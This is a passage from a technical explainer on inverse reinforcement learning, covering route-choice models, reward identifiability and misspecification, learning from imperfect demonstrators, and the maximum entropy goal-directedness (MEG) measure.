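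The second test simulated the mechanic with the car that won't start, whose possible tests and repairs differed in cost, profit and time. The causal model predicted the mechanic's next action better than a model based on past frequencies, even with a tenth of the training data. This test favoured the causal model more than the first did, because the simulation added Gaussian noise to each action's value and the mechanic then chose the action with the highest total. This produces choice probabilities much like the method's own.

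The third test measured control instead of prediction. The group learned a cost function from five imperfect simulated flights of a hovering helicopter, then computed the best controller for it. The controller performed at least as well as the demonstrations, as the theory guarantees for quadratic costs. Maximum margin planning did badly because no cost function made the flawed flights optimal.

### Route recommendation in Google Maps

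In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison between path-based and action-based models on a far larger scale. Their road graph had about 200 million states, and they used 110 million trips for training and 10 million for validation. They compared methods in nine metropolitan areas before training a global model for driving. They counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the driver's entire route.

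| Reward | Action-based: correct routes | Maximum entropy: correct routes | Action-based: log-loss | Maximum entropy: log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 45.24% | 45.21% | 3.93 | 4.44 |
| Neural network | 46.17% | 45.44% | 3.62 | 3.73 |
| Separate weight for each link | 49.00% | 49.22% | 26.84 | 26.75 |
| Network plus link weights | 49.88% | 50.07% | 2.97 | 2.89 |

The method no longer has the clear advantage over the action-based model that it had in Pittsburgh. With a linear reward, the action-based model's log-loss is half a nat lower, and for mopeds and scooters it also predicts more routes correctly with the most detailed reward. Accuracy rises by almost five percentage points from the simplest reward to the most detailed, but differs by less than one point between the two models.

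Some of the link weights correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it has a gate, which is never closed. The model learned to offset the mistake with a large positive reward.

In the third row, link weights on their own have an accuracy about four percentage points higher than the linear reward, but roughly six times the log-loss. Large weights probably make the model assign nearly all the probability to one route, which produces a large log-loss whenever a driver chooses another. This matters little in Google Maps, which recommends only the route with the highest reward, but it would be a serious fault in a forecast.

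The final system uses a compromise called Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, which applies the soft recursion for a fixed number of steps and assumes the traveler takes the best route after that. It is equivalent to the action-based model with one step and to maximum entropy with infinitely many. Ten steps gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may consider many routes over the next stretch of road and approximate the rest. The evidence for this is weak, since the gains over the next-best method were only 0.4% for driving and 0.2% for two-wheelers, and the significance threshold was a lenient 0.122.

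The global model predicts 49.6% of driving routes exactly, compared with 42.8% for travel time plus hand-tuned penalties. This is the reported relative improvement of about 16%. The group learned a reward instead of a policy partly because they can compute each link's reward once and then use fast route-finding software for any destination, while a learned policy would need to run at every step of every request. The study did not compare its methods with direct imitation by a neural network, so it doesn't show which would predict better.

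Maximum entropy also proved unstable when rewards came close to zero, because a road network contains loops. Suppose a driver at the last junction can either finish the trip at no cost or drive around one of two blocks, at cost c, and return to the same junction. The soft value V satisfies

e^V = 1 + 2e^(−c) e^V,

so the driver finishes the trip immediately with probability 1 − 2e^(−c). When c is 3, the probability is 0.90, but when c is 1, it is only 0.26. When c is log 2 or less, the equation has no finite solution, because the endless variety of circuits outweighs their cost. Barnes and colleagues prove the general version of this condition, and they avoided the problem through careful initial values and learning rates. Real drivers don't circle the block because there are many ways to do it.

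### The economists' version of the model

Economists derive the same choice probabilities without mentioning entropy. In a dynamic discrete choice model, the agent always takes the best action, but part of each action's reward is hidden from the observer. In state s, the agent chooses the action a with the highest

Q(s,a) + ε(a),

where the agent sees the "shock" ε(a) and the observer doesn't. Suppose the shocks have mean zero, are independent across actions and decisions, and follow the extreme value distribution with scale 1. Then the observer sees each action with probability exp Q(s,a) / Σ exp Q(s,a'), and the average value of the best action is log Σ exp Q(s,a'). These are the policy and the soft value from the backward recursion.

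Rawat and Rust, in their August 2026 survey, call the two models "nearly isomorphic". They also show that the entropy bonus is the average hidden reward from the chosen action, because the shock for action a averages −log π(a|s) when the agent chooses a. The commuter waits in a quarter of jams, and the shock in favour of waiting then averages 1.386. In the other three quarters the commuter takes the detour, and the shock in its favour averages 0.288. The average over all jams is 0.562, which is the entropy of the choice in a jam.

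Since the predictions are identical, choice data of this kind can't show whether a driver has hidden reasons, likes variety or sometimes makes mistakes. The difference matters when someone uses the model to judge a policy. If the city bans waiting in jams, the soft value of a jam falls from 1.386 to 1.099. In the economic model, this drop is a real loss to drivers, who sometimes had a good reason to wait, but if the entropy only represents the observer's ignorance, the ban doesn't make them worse off.

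Rawat and Rust mention another interpretation, from Matejka and McKay (2015), in which entropy measures the effort of finding out about the options. Matejka and McKay's derivation covers a single decision, and extending it to a sequence of decisions requires keeping track of what the agent has learned.

The assumptions are easier to question in the economic version. A commuter with an early meeting has the same reason to hurry when leaving home and when reaching a traffic jam, but the model treats shocks as independent across decisions, so that reason doesn't carry over from one to the next. Economists can allow for persistent or normally distributed shocks, but they then lose the simple formulas and need much more computation.

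There is some evidence that models in this tradition predict well in new conditions. Rawat and Rust cite two field experiments in which a model fitted to the control group accurately predicted how the treated group's behaviour would change.

### Listing the same action twice

The assumption that shocks are independent across actions distorts the predicted probabilities when two actions are effectively the same. Suppose the commuter's detour can pass either side of a church, and the observer lists the two ways separately. With the weight still at log 3, the options in a jam have exponentiated values of 3, 3 and 1. The total probability of a detour rises from 3/4 to 6/7, although the driver has gained nothing important. The soft value of a jam also rises, which makes the back road more attractive at home.

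| Actions listed in a jam | Weight | Back road | Either detour | On-time average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, detour | 1.099 | 0.776 | 0.750 | 0.679 |
| Wait, two detours | 1.099 | 0.821 | 0.857 | 0.762 |
| Wait, two detours, weight refitted | 0.670 | 0.756 | 0.796 | 0.679 |

Refitting the weight restores the on-time average and much of the original forecast, but the weight falls by 39% because the observer's list changed.

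In the economic model, each listing has its own shock, so two listings give detours two chances to look unusually good. That would be reasonable for two very different detours, but the shocks for detours around two sides of a church should be almost equal. If they are exactly equal, the probability stays at 3/4.

When the dynamics are deterministic, the ratio between the probabilities of two routes depends only on their rewards, whatever other routes are available. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives.

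Researchers disagree about whether equally good routes should be equally likely when some of them share a road. In the Pittsburgh study, Ziebart and colleagues considered three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch of road. The action-based model gives the separate route a probability of one half and the other two a quarter each. Ziebart and colleagues regarded this as an error, known as label bias, because they thought all three routes should be equally likely. They also pointed out that the probabilities change on the return journey, when the routes divide at different places. Mai and colleagues treat the same probabilities as sensible in their own three-route example.

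An experiment in *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) supports Mai's group. Participants chose a path around an obstacle in the middle of a grid. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% chose the left. A second group of participants saw the same left path and three similar paths on the right, all equally short. The standard model predicts that 23% of them would choose the left, but 41% did.

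The second group had 37 people, so the 41% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. That is precise enough to reject the standard prediction at the 5% level but not to show that extra paths have no effect. The participants also chose between complete paths drawn on a screen, which is easier than comparing routes while driving.

### Repairs for similar options

If the observer knows that two listings are the same action, halving the weight of each detour brings their combined weight back to 3 and restores the probability of 3/4. Real options are seldom exact copies, so the harder problem is deciding how similar they are.

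Bobu and colleagues divide the weight of each trajectory by a measure of how many similar trajectories there are:

p(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ'),

where R(ξ) is the total reward of trajectory ξ, and s is a similarity score that falls as the features of two trajectories move apart. Each of three nearly identical paths then gets about a third of its normal weight. For the experiment, this model predicts 47.5% on the left, which is statistically compatible with the observed 41%. It still missed the participants' preference for one of the three paths on the right. The observer must also choose the features that define similarity, and these can include features that don't affect the reward, such as which side of the obstacle a path takes.

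Mai and colleagues instead change the entropy. In their generalised causal entropy, the state-by-state weights on log-loss act as temperatures μ(s), and the soft value becomes

V(s) = μ(s) log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/μ(s)).

With a low temperature at a trivial fork, the extra option adds little to the value of reaching the fork. The low temperature also breaks the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In a three-route example with μ = 0.5 at the fork, two routes overlap and the third is separate. One of the overlapping routes is at first nearly as probable as the separate route, but improving the other overlapping route makes it less than 0.4 times as probable as the separate one.

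On 1,832 taxi trips in a network of 7,288 road links, the generalised model matched 89.3% of the links in test trips, compared with 87.6% for standard maximum causal entropy. Its log-loss was about 0.12 nats per trip lower. But the generalised model also used features for how links connect and how much routes overlap, which the standard model lacked, so some of the improvement may come from these features rather than the new entropy.

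The generalised model's advantage looks larger in a simulated five-by-five grid, where the log-loss fell from about 13.3 to 6.0 nats a run. This result provides little evidence about similar options, because the simulated agent was exactly optimal. The standard model could represent the agent's true reward, and with that reward it would usually divide probability only between two equally good moves, for a log-loss of about 7 nats a run. A loss of 13.3 therefore suggests that training failed to find good weights.

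Other entropies don't necessarily reduce the harm from duplicate actions. Lee and colleagues extended their Tsallis method to continuous actions and unknown dynamics by training a policy and a reward in turn, but the method can make duplicates more harmful. Suppose being on time is worth 0.5 in their model. In a jam, the detour then has probability 0.75, about the same as before. If the observer lists the detour twice, its total probability rises to 1 and waiting has probability 0, whereas under the standard entropy the total rises only to 0.857.

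### Random slips and systematic errors

The standard model allows for mistakes, but an action with a higher Q-value is always more likely than one with a lower Q-value, so large mistakes are rarer than small ones. People who make the same mistake repeatedly don't fit this pattern.

Two commuters both want to be on time. The first takes the back road on 90% of mornings and the detour in 90% of jams, and otherwise makes a mistake. The second also takes the back road on 90% of mornings, but waits in 90% of jams because he wrongly believes the detour is usually blocked. The observer fits the model to how often each commuter arrives on time.

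| | Random slips | False belief |
|---|---|---|
| On-time average | 0.855 | 0.495 |
| Back road: actual | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Back road: predicted | 0.902 | 0.633 |
| Detour: actual | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| Detour: predicted | 0.897 | 0.564 |
| Log-loss above the driver's own entropy (nats) | less than 0.001 | 0.403 |

The model predicts the first driver almost perfectly but is badly wrong about the second, and more mornings of data wouldn't help. With a positive weight on punctuality, the model can never make waiting more likely than the detour. The expected log-loss is still the guaranteed 0.874 nats, but a model that allowed for the false belief could reduce it to 0.471.

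The observer could correct the forecast under present conditions by adding a feature for waiting in jams, but the model would then represent the driver's mistaken belief as a preference for traffic jams. If the driver learned from a road sign that the detour was open, they would probably start using it, but the model would still predict waiting.

Separating beliefs from preferences requires outside information about one of them. In professional tennis, Rawat and Rust point out, an observer can safely assume that a server wants to win the game. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025) used this assumption to infer what servers believe about their chances when they aim in each direction, and attributed poor choices to distorted beliefs. Most everyday behaviour has no such obvious goal. Rawat and Rust note that little work has yet been done on inferring the rewards of people with limited reasoning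 ability, or on telling whether they choose badly because they can't work out the best action or because their beliefs are wrong.

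## What the recovered reward does and does not reveal

The model can forecast the commuter's choices very accurately even if its weight misdescribes what the commuter wants. The log-loss guarantee concerns only the policy. We can interpret θ as the agent's preferences only if the agent really chooses by the soft recursion and no other reward would lead to the same choices. The second condition can fail even with unlimited data.

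### One free number for every state

Suppose an observer knows the policy π exactly, and every action has a positive probability. Pick any function V that gives each state a number, and define the reward by the formula that the two-stage offline methods use:

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s') | s,a].

If V is the soft value for this reward, each action is worth

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s') | s,a] = log π(a|s) + V(s).

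The logarithm of the sum of exp Q over actions is then V(s) + log 1 = V(s), because the action probabilities sum to 1. So V satisfies the soft equations, which have only one solution when γ is below 1. The resulting policy, exp(Q − V), is π. An agent with this reward therefore behaves exactly as observed, whichever V the observer picked.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove this and show that every reward that fits the policy has this form. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state.

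An agent moves between two rooms, A and B. At each step, it chooses B as its next room with probability 0.8, whichever room it is in. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, all three rewards below produce this policy. The last column gives the probability of choosing B if the reward stayed the same but γ were 0.5.

| What the reward favours | V(A) | V(B) | A to A | A to B | B to A | B to B | Chance of B at γ = 0.5 |
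|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing B | 0 | 0 | −1.609 | −0.223 | −1.609 | −0.223 | 0.800 |
| Being in B | 0 | 1.540 | −1.609 | −1.609 | −0.069 | −0.069 | 0.684 |
| Leaving B | 0 | 10 | −1.609 | −9.223 | 8.391 | 0.777 | 0.068 |

With γ = 0.9, the agent chooses B four times out of five, even though the last reward gives it a penalty of 9.223 for going back in. That reward looks like one for an agent that strongly prefers to leave B.

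These rewards differ by potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. Shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s', where Φ is any function of the state. Here Φ is −V. The discounted additions cancel along a trajectory, except for −Φ at the starting state, so shaping changes every policy's expected total discounted reward by the same amount.

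If the reward can also depend on the next state, there is a further ambiguity, because only its average over next states affects behaviour. A soft-optimal agent, which maximises expected reward plus causal entropy, treats a fair gamble for 4 the same as a fair gamble for 1,000. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that there are no other ambiguities for a soft-optimal agent whose temperature the observer knows. Therefore, as long as the dynamics and discount factor stay the same, every reward that fits ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, and a policy that is optimal for one is optimal for the other.

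### What narrows the ambiguity

The commuter's weight of log 3 is unique because the observer allowed only one feature. Two different weights could give the same policy only if their rewards differed by shaping, which would require every policy to have the same on-time average, and here the averages differ. Without the restriction to one feature, setting V = 0 gives another reward that predicts the same behaviour but depends on the choices themselves and not on punctuality: −0.254 for the back road, −1.496 for the main road, −0.288 for the detour and −1.386 for waiting. The observer excluded this reward by choosing the feature, without any evidence against it.

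Another restriction is to let the reward depend only on the state. Then V must satisfy

log π(a|s) − log π(a'|s) = γ(E[V(s') | s,a] − E[V(s') | s,a'])

for every state and pair of actions. There are usually more equations than unknowns, so the data can contradict this restriction. If a solution exists, Cao and colleagues show that the reward is unique up to an added constant exactly when no function, other than a constant, has the same expected next value for every action in each state. The two rooms meet this condition. The only state-based reward that fits makes being in B worth 1.540 more than being in A.

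More observations can replace such assumptions. In the two rooms, an agent with the same reward but a discount factor of 0.5 would reveal which of the three rewards is right. In general, two agents with the same reward satisfy

log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s')] = log π₂(a|s) + V₂(s) − γ₂E₂[V₂(s')],

where the subscripts on E allow for different dynamics. These are nk linear equations in 2n unknown values. According to Cao and colleagues, the two agents determine the reward up to a constant if their environments are "value-distinguishing". This means that if we delete the logarithms, the equations have no solutions except those in which V₁ or V₂ is constant.

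*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a test that a computer can run. The coefficients form a matrix with one row for each state-action pair and 2n columns. The reward can be recovered from the agents, up to a constant, if and only if this matrix has rank 2n − 1. If only the discount factors differ, the test reduces to the condition for a state-based reward with one agent. In experiments on a grid of 100 squares, the paper recovers the reward both from agents with two different levels of random movement and from agents with two different discount factors.

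A fixed end can also help identify the reward, if the reward doesn't change over time and the observer knows what the final state is worth. If nothing follows the last choice of room, an agent that values being in B would choose at random, while one that values choosing B would still choose it with probability 0.8. Cao and colleagues show that d + 1 steps are enough if the dynamics are deterministic and the agent can stay in its starting state and reach every other state within d moves.

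Some parts of a reward cannot be recovered, no matter how many agents the observer watches. The commuter may enjoy sunny mornings, but this doesn't affect which road they choose, because their choice doesn't change the weather. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identifiable when part of the state evolves independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. One of their examples is a standard model of a firm's investment, in which productivity changes at random. The matrix has rank 552, but identifying the reward would require rank 799. When they restrict the reward to three known features, such as sales and the cost of investment, the extended test succeeds and the firm's reward is fully determined.

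Passing the test doesn't guarantee a useful estimate. If the discount factors in the two rooms are 0.9 and 0.89, the observer calculates V(B) − V(A) by dividing a small change in log-odds by 0.01, so an error of 0.05 in that change becomes an error of 5 in V(B) − V(A).

### Reward scale and randomness

Observing behavior in more environments does not determine the scale of the reward. Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows the temperature. If the temperature is unknown, even two agents reveal only the ratio of reward to temperature, since doubling both leaves every policy unchanged.

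Comparing people by their fitted weights can mislead, because the weights partly reflect how consistently each person chooses. A city that used them to decide whose road to repair would favour people who choose consistently, whether or not they care more about being on time.

Ratios between one person's weights don't depend on the temperature. If a commuter's weight is 1.1 for being on time and −0.2 for each pound of toll, being on time is worth £5.50 to them at any temperature. Assuming the wrong temperature also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

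### When the agent is not soft-optimal

If the reward is unrestricted, the formula for r can be used to compute a reward that perfectly fits any policy with positive probabilities. A perfect fit is therefore not evidence that the agent is soft-optimal.

Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that when the maximum causal entropy model is wrong about the agent, the recovered reward is guaranteed to rank policies correctly only if the error is in the temperature. The guarantee doesn't cover Boltzmann-rational agents, which choose actions with probability proportional to exp Q\*, as in the action-based model of route choice. That model did about as well as maximum entropy on Google Maps, so the two can be hard to tell apart from data.

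In the commuter example, the mistake can reverse the sign of the inferred weight. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational driver values being on time at 0.2. The back road and the detour each have Q\* = 0.2, so the driver takes each with probability 0.550 and is on time on 42.6% of mornings. A soft-optimal driver who doesn't care about punctuality would be on time on 43.9% of mornings, so an observer who assumes the driver is soft-optimal fits a weight of −0.064.

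| | True driver | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Value of being on time | 0.2 | −0.064 |
| Probability of back road | 0.550 | 0.574 |
| Probability of detour in a jam | 0.550 | 0.484 |
| Best policy for this value | Always on time | Always late |

The forecast is nearly perfect, with a log-loss 0.004 nats a morning above the driver's own entropy. But optimising the fitted reward on the driver's behalf would make the driver late every day. The sign is wrong for any true value between 0 and about 0.25.

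*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the size of such errors using a distance between rewards that ignores shaping, scale and anything else that doesn't affect the ranking of policies. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. The paper proves that for any behavioural model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward, two policies can be arbitrarily close while their rewards are almost as far apart as possible.

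It can be hard to tell from the data which policies an agent prefers when the agent seems nearly indifferent. Weights of 0.01 and −0.01 rank the commuter's policies in opposite orders, but the on-time averages they predict differ by only 0.004. After 100 mornings, the standard error is about ten times that difference, so the data can't reliably distinguish the two weights. These cases can still matter to the commuter, because a small weight can also come from someone who cares a great deal but chooses erratically.

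These worst-case results don't show how large the errors usually are. In the earlier example of random slips, the fitted weight was positive and the forecast was almost perfect, although the driver wasn't soft-optimal. The false belief about the detour caused far larger errors.

### Several imperfect demonstrators

Data often come from several people of different ability. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) replace the model of random choice with an upper bound, declared by the observer, on how far each demonstrator's expected reward falls short of the best possible. A reward is feasible if it keeps every demonstrator within their bound. Adding a demonstrator can shrink the feasible set but not enlarge it.

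The baseline for comparison is a maximum causal entropy model in which all demonstrators share one reward. The observer fixes each demonstrator k's inverse temperature β_k (one divided by the temperature) in advance from the declared bound. In the counterexample, demonstrators choose once between two actions, the first of which is better. One good demonstrator nearly always chooses the first action, and several bad ones always choose the second.

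Suppose one good demonstrator is right 99% of the time, two bad ones are always wrong, and every β is 1. Maximum likelihood matches the pooled share of correct choices, 0.99/3 = 0.33, so it gives the worse action a reward 0.71 higher than the better one. If the declared bound for the good demonstrator is 0.01, the feasible set excludes any reward that favours the worse action by more than about 0.01. Kim and colleagues prove that, for any fixed positive β, enough bad demonstrators can always make maximum likelihood favour the worse action.

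The number of bad demonstrators needed to make the worse action look better depends heavily on β. If the observer assigns them β = 0.01, it takes more than 120 of them to make that action look better by 0.5. The pooled estimate is a good forecast of what a randomly chosen demonstrator will do, but it fails as an estimate of which action is better.

Kim and colleagues also prove that one can identify good behaviour from the feasible set even if no demonstrator is near-optimal, as long as the demonstrators' mistakes are varied enough. They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew about only one. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best policy when both were scored by the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with their method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with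 the baseline.

A second test used a small language model trained on arithmetic tasks with five demonstrators, each competent with one of five tools. The learned model preferred the right answer to one with an error 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the baseline.

The grid comparison may put the baseline at a disadvantage because it fixes both the scale of the reward and the temperature. It requires rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1 over all 2,000 state-action pairs, and it sets β to 1. In the standard method, the size of the weights adjusts to how consistent the demonstrators are. The new method has a weakness too, since the observer must supply the bounds. If the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance. The feasible set also includes a constant reward, so they choose the reward under which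 the demonstrators most outperform a policy known to be bad.

### Using the reward somewhere else

A reward learned in one environment is often intended for use in another. Changing only the starting state does not affect whether the reward transfers, but changing the discount factor or the dynamics can.

Suppose the observer learns r with discount factor γ₁, and someone then optimises it with γ₂. The reward can be rewritten as

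r(s,a) = log π(a|s) − (γ₁ − γ₂)E[V(s') | s,a] + (V(s) − γ₂E[V(s') | s,a]).

The last bracket is shaping for the new discount factor, so it has no effect on behaviour. The middle term does, and it depends on V, which the data do not determine. In the two rooms, choosing V(B) = 200 gives a reward that fits perfectly at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.89, the middle term subtracts 2 from the reward for choosing B, which outweighs B's original advantage of 1.386, so the best policy is to choose A every time.

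Small changes in the dynamics can have the same effect. With a fair coin, a bet that pays 1,000 on heads and loses 1,000 on tails is indistinguishable from the reverse bet. If heads comes up 51% of the time, the first bet has an expected value of 20 and the reverse bet has an expected value of −20.

Skalse and Abate prove in their longer 2024 paper that, without restrictions on the reward, any change in the dynamics can produce the maximum distance of 1 between the learned and true rewards. So can any change in the discount factor, unless actions have no effect on the next state. They also show in their other 2024 paper that fitting the reward with a slightly wrong discount factor or model of the dynamics can cause a large error. Both results rely on extreme rewards. If V varies by no more than 10 in the two rooms, changing the discount factor by 0.01 changes the log-odds of choosing B by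 at most 0.1.

Larger changes can cause trouble even with modest rewards. Suppose the city widens the main road, which now always gets the commuter in on time, and closes the detour, so that a jam always means being late. The reward for punctuality and the reward for the choices themselves predicted identical behaviour before the change. They now disagree:

| Reward | Predicted probability of main road | Best policy | On-time average of best policy |
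|---|---|---|---|
| log 3 for being on time | 0.634 | Main road | 1 |
| log π for each choice | 0.366 | Back road | 0.5 |

Predicting an agent's behaviour within one environment doesn't require its true reward, because all rewards that fit give the same forecast. Skalse and Abate likewise accept that someone who only wants to imitate an agent doesn't need to know its real preferences. But the table shows that the choice of reward affects forecasts once the environment changes. Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when policy does, so past patterns of behaviour are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy.

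Predicting behaviour in a new environment may not require the whole reward. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward that fits two observed agents also gives the right policy in a third environment exactly when observing an agent there would reveal nothing more about the reward. On a grid with random wind, they could never identify the reward, but after observing agents under four different wind distributions they could predict behaviour under others. In the investment model, observing two firms facing different levels of uncertainty was enough to predict behaviour at a third, much higher level.

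Judging whether a change makes people better off requires knowing their preferences as well as predicting their behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark's high tax on new cars, which had varied too little for past data to show what a cut would do. In the study, Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences and simulated other tax rates. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. The conclusion about welfare depends on the estimated preferences being right, and matching what Danes did under the old tax can't establish that they are.

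## Measuring goal-directedness by the log-loss a goal saves

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour. An observer can also start with a reward and ask how much it helps predict the behaviour. If a goal predicts a system's choices no better than guessing, the behaviour is no evidence that the system pursues that goal. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures the improvement over guessing, using the same policies and log-loss as before.

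### The intentional stance

The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. In the physical stance, the observer uses the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics. In the design stance, the observer assumes that it will work as designed, for example that an alarm clock will ring at the time it is set for. In the intentional stance, the observer treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants.

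Dennett argues that anything whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts really has beliefs. Whether the strategy works is objective, but the only way to find out is to try it. It works for people, most animals, chess computers and, in a modest way, thermostats.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposed that data contain a real pattern if they can be described in fewer bits than it takes to list every item. Listing the dots of a 900-dot picture takes 900 bits. If the picture shows five black bars with a few stray dots, giving the rule for the bars and listing the exceptions takes far fewer. MEG makes a similar comparison for behaviour, with uniform guessing in place of the full list and a goal in place of the rule.

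### From a goal to a set of predictions

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define the measure for a policy π and a utility function U, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. The calculation has three steps:

1. List every level of expected utility that some policy can attain.
2. For each level, find the maximum causal entropy policy that attains it. These policies model agents that pursue U with more or less skill and are otherwise as random as possible.
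3. Find the model that predicts π with the lowest expected log-loss, and subtract this loss from the loss of uniform guessing.

If π_u is the model for level u and there are |A| actions at each decision, then

MEG_U(π) = max_u E_π[Σ (log π_u(A_t|S_t) − log(1/|A|))].

In a Markov decision process, each model comes from the soft recursion with reward βU. The rationality parameter β is the inverse of the temperature and can take any value from minus infinity to infinity.

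In the paper's main example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and moves towards it with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese has utility 1 and missing it has utility −1. The models move towards the cheese with probability

e^β / (e^β + e^−β),

which equals 0.8 when β = log 2. This model's expected log-loss is 0.500 nats and that of uniform guessing is 0.693, so the mouse's MEG is 0.193 nats, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always gets the cheese is perfectly predictable with infinite β, and its MEG is 0.693 nats, or 1 bit.

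These figures are also savings in code length. Recording 1,000 moves of the first mouse takes about 722 bits on average for a reader who sees where the cheese is, compared with 1,000 bits for a reader who doesn't know about the mouse's goal. The second mouse's moves take no bits for a reader who sees where the cheese is.

The search over all levels of utility makes the measure independent of the utility's scale. Doubling U halves the best β and leaves the set of models unchanged. If the observer instead fixed β at 1, the predicted probability of moving towards the cheese would be 0.881 with the original utilities and 0.982 with doubled ones. For the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time, doubling would raise the log-loss from 0.527 to 0.818 nats, which is worse than uniform guessing, even though both utility functions describe the same preference.

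### The score depends only on expected utility

The model that predicts a system best is the one with the same expected utility as the system. Its expected log-loss is the same for every policy with that expected utility, by the equaliser argument, and equals the model's own causal entropy. With T decisions of |A| options each, this gives

MEG_U(π) = T log |A| − H\*(u),

where u is the system's expected utility and H\*(u) is the highest causal entropy that any policy with that expected utility can have. Two very different policies therefore have the same score if they earn the same expected utility. Since H\* is concave and peaks at the uniform policy, the score never falls as expected utility moves further from what random choices would earn, in either direction.

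This requires every run to have the same number of decisions and options. The commuter can meet the requirement by making a second two-way choice every morning that has an effect only in a jam. With punctuality as the utility, the drivers from earlier sections then have these scores:

| Driver | On-time average | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Always on time | 1 | 1.040 |
| Random slips | 0.855 | 0.533 |
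| All the drivers who match the original average | 0.679 | 0.208 |
| False belief that the detour is usually blocked | 0.495 | 0.034 |
| Flips a coin for each choice | 0.375 | 0 |
| Always late | 0 | 0.693 |

The driver who is always late scores higher than the one who is on time on 85.5% of mornings. MacDermott and colleagues accept such results because they want to measure how unlikely a level of performance is to be accidental, and never being on time is also unlikely to be accidental. They suggest that anyone who disagrees could make the score negative for policies that do worse than random.

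The low score of the driver with the false belief is harder to defend. This driver wants to be on time as much as the driver with random slips does, but a false belief can lower the score just as a weak goal can.

### Bounds and a corrected proof

MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG lies between zero and T log |A|. The upper limit holds because log-loss is never negative. A policy reaches this limit if it is the only optimal policy or the only worst one. The punctual commuter scores 1.5 bits out of a possible 2 because the second choice doesn't matter on mornings when the back road is clear.

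The original proof of the lower limit was wrong. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader pointed out that log-loss has no upper limit, so a prediction can be worse than uniform guessing by any amount. A co-author agreed that the proof failed but maintained that the result was true, and replaced the proof. The new proof uses the fact that the uniform policy is always one of the models, since no other policy has as much entropy. The best model therefore predicts at least as well as uniform guessing.

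The same reader objected that the upper limit depends on the optimal policy being unique. The reply was that following one of many optimal policies is weaker evidence of a goal, because it is more likely to happen by chance. In the extreme case of a constant utility, every policy is optimal, so the score is zero.

A third result is that a system has no goal-directedness towards anything it can't affect. If a commuter's choices don't change the weather, every policy has the same expected amount of sunshine. The uniform policy is then the only model, so MEG with respect to sunshine is zero, however predictable the commuter is.

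### Computing the score

To compute MEG for a known utility, the observer uses the gradient method for learning reward weights, with the utility as the only feature and β as its weight. Each step changes β in proportion to the system's expected utility minus the model's. For an optimal system, β may grow forever, but MEG still converges.

Sometimes the observer suspects that a system has a goal but doesn't know what it is. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to change its users' preferences. The observer then searches over a class of utility functions, such as those a neural network can represent, and reports the highest score found. The search may miss the best utility function, so the reported score is only a lower bound.

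Another option is to choose some target variables and allow every utility function that depends on them. For the mouse and its cheese, the scale of the utility function is irrelevant, so only three cases matter: wanting cheese, wanting to avoid it and being indifferent. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect a distant outcome only through some nearer ones, its score for the nearer outcomes is at least as high as its score for the distant one. This is because each nearer outcome can be given the average utility of what follows from it, which produces the same models. An observer can therefore look for evidence of a long-term goal in the nearer outcomes.

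The observer needs access to the environment to work out what each model would achieve there, but can use recorded runs in place of the system itself. The resulting estimate, which MacDermott and colleagues describe as unbiased, is unbiased only for a model chosen in advance. Choosing the best β from the same records biases the score upward. A mouse that moves at random would score about 0.05 nats on average over ten recorded moves, and a larger class of utilities would produce a larger bias.

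### Experiments in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right without entering the cliff squares between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one square further up than intended. The goal square gives a reward of 10, each cliff square gives −10 and every other square gives −1. For the unknown-utility score, a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units assigned a utility to each square.

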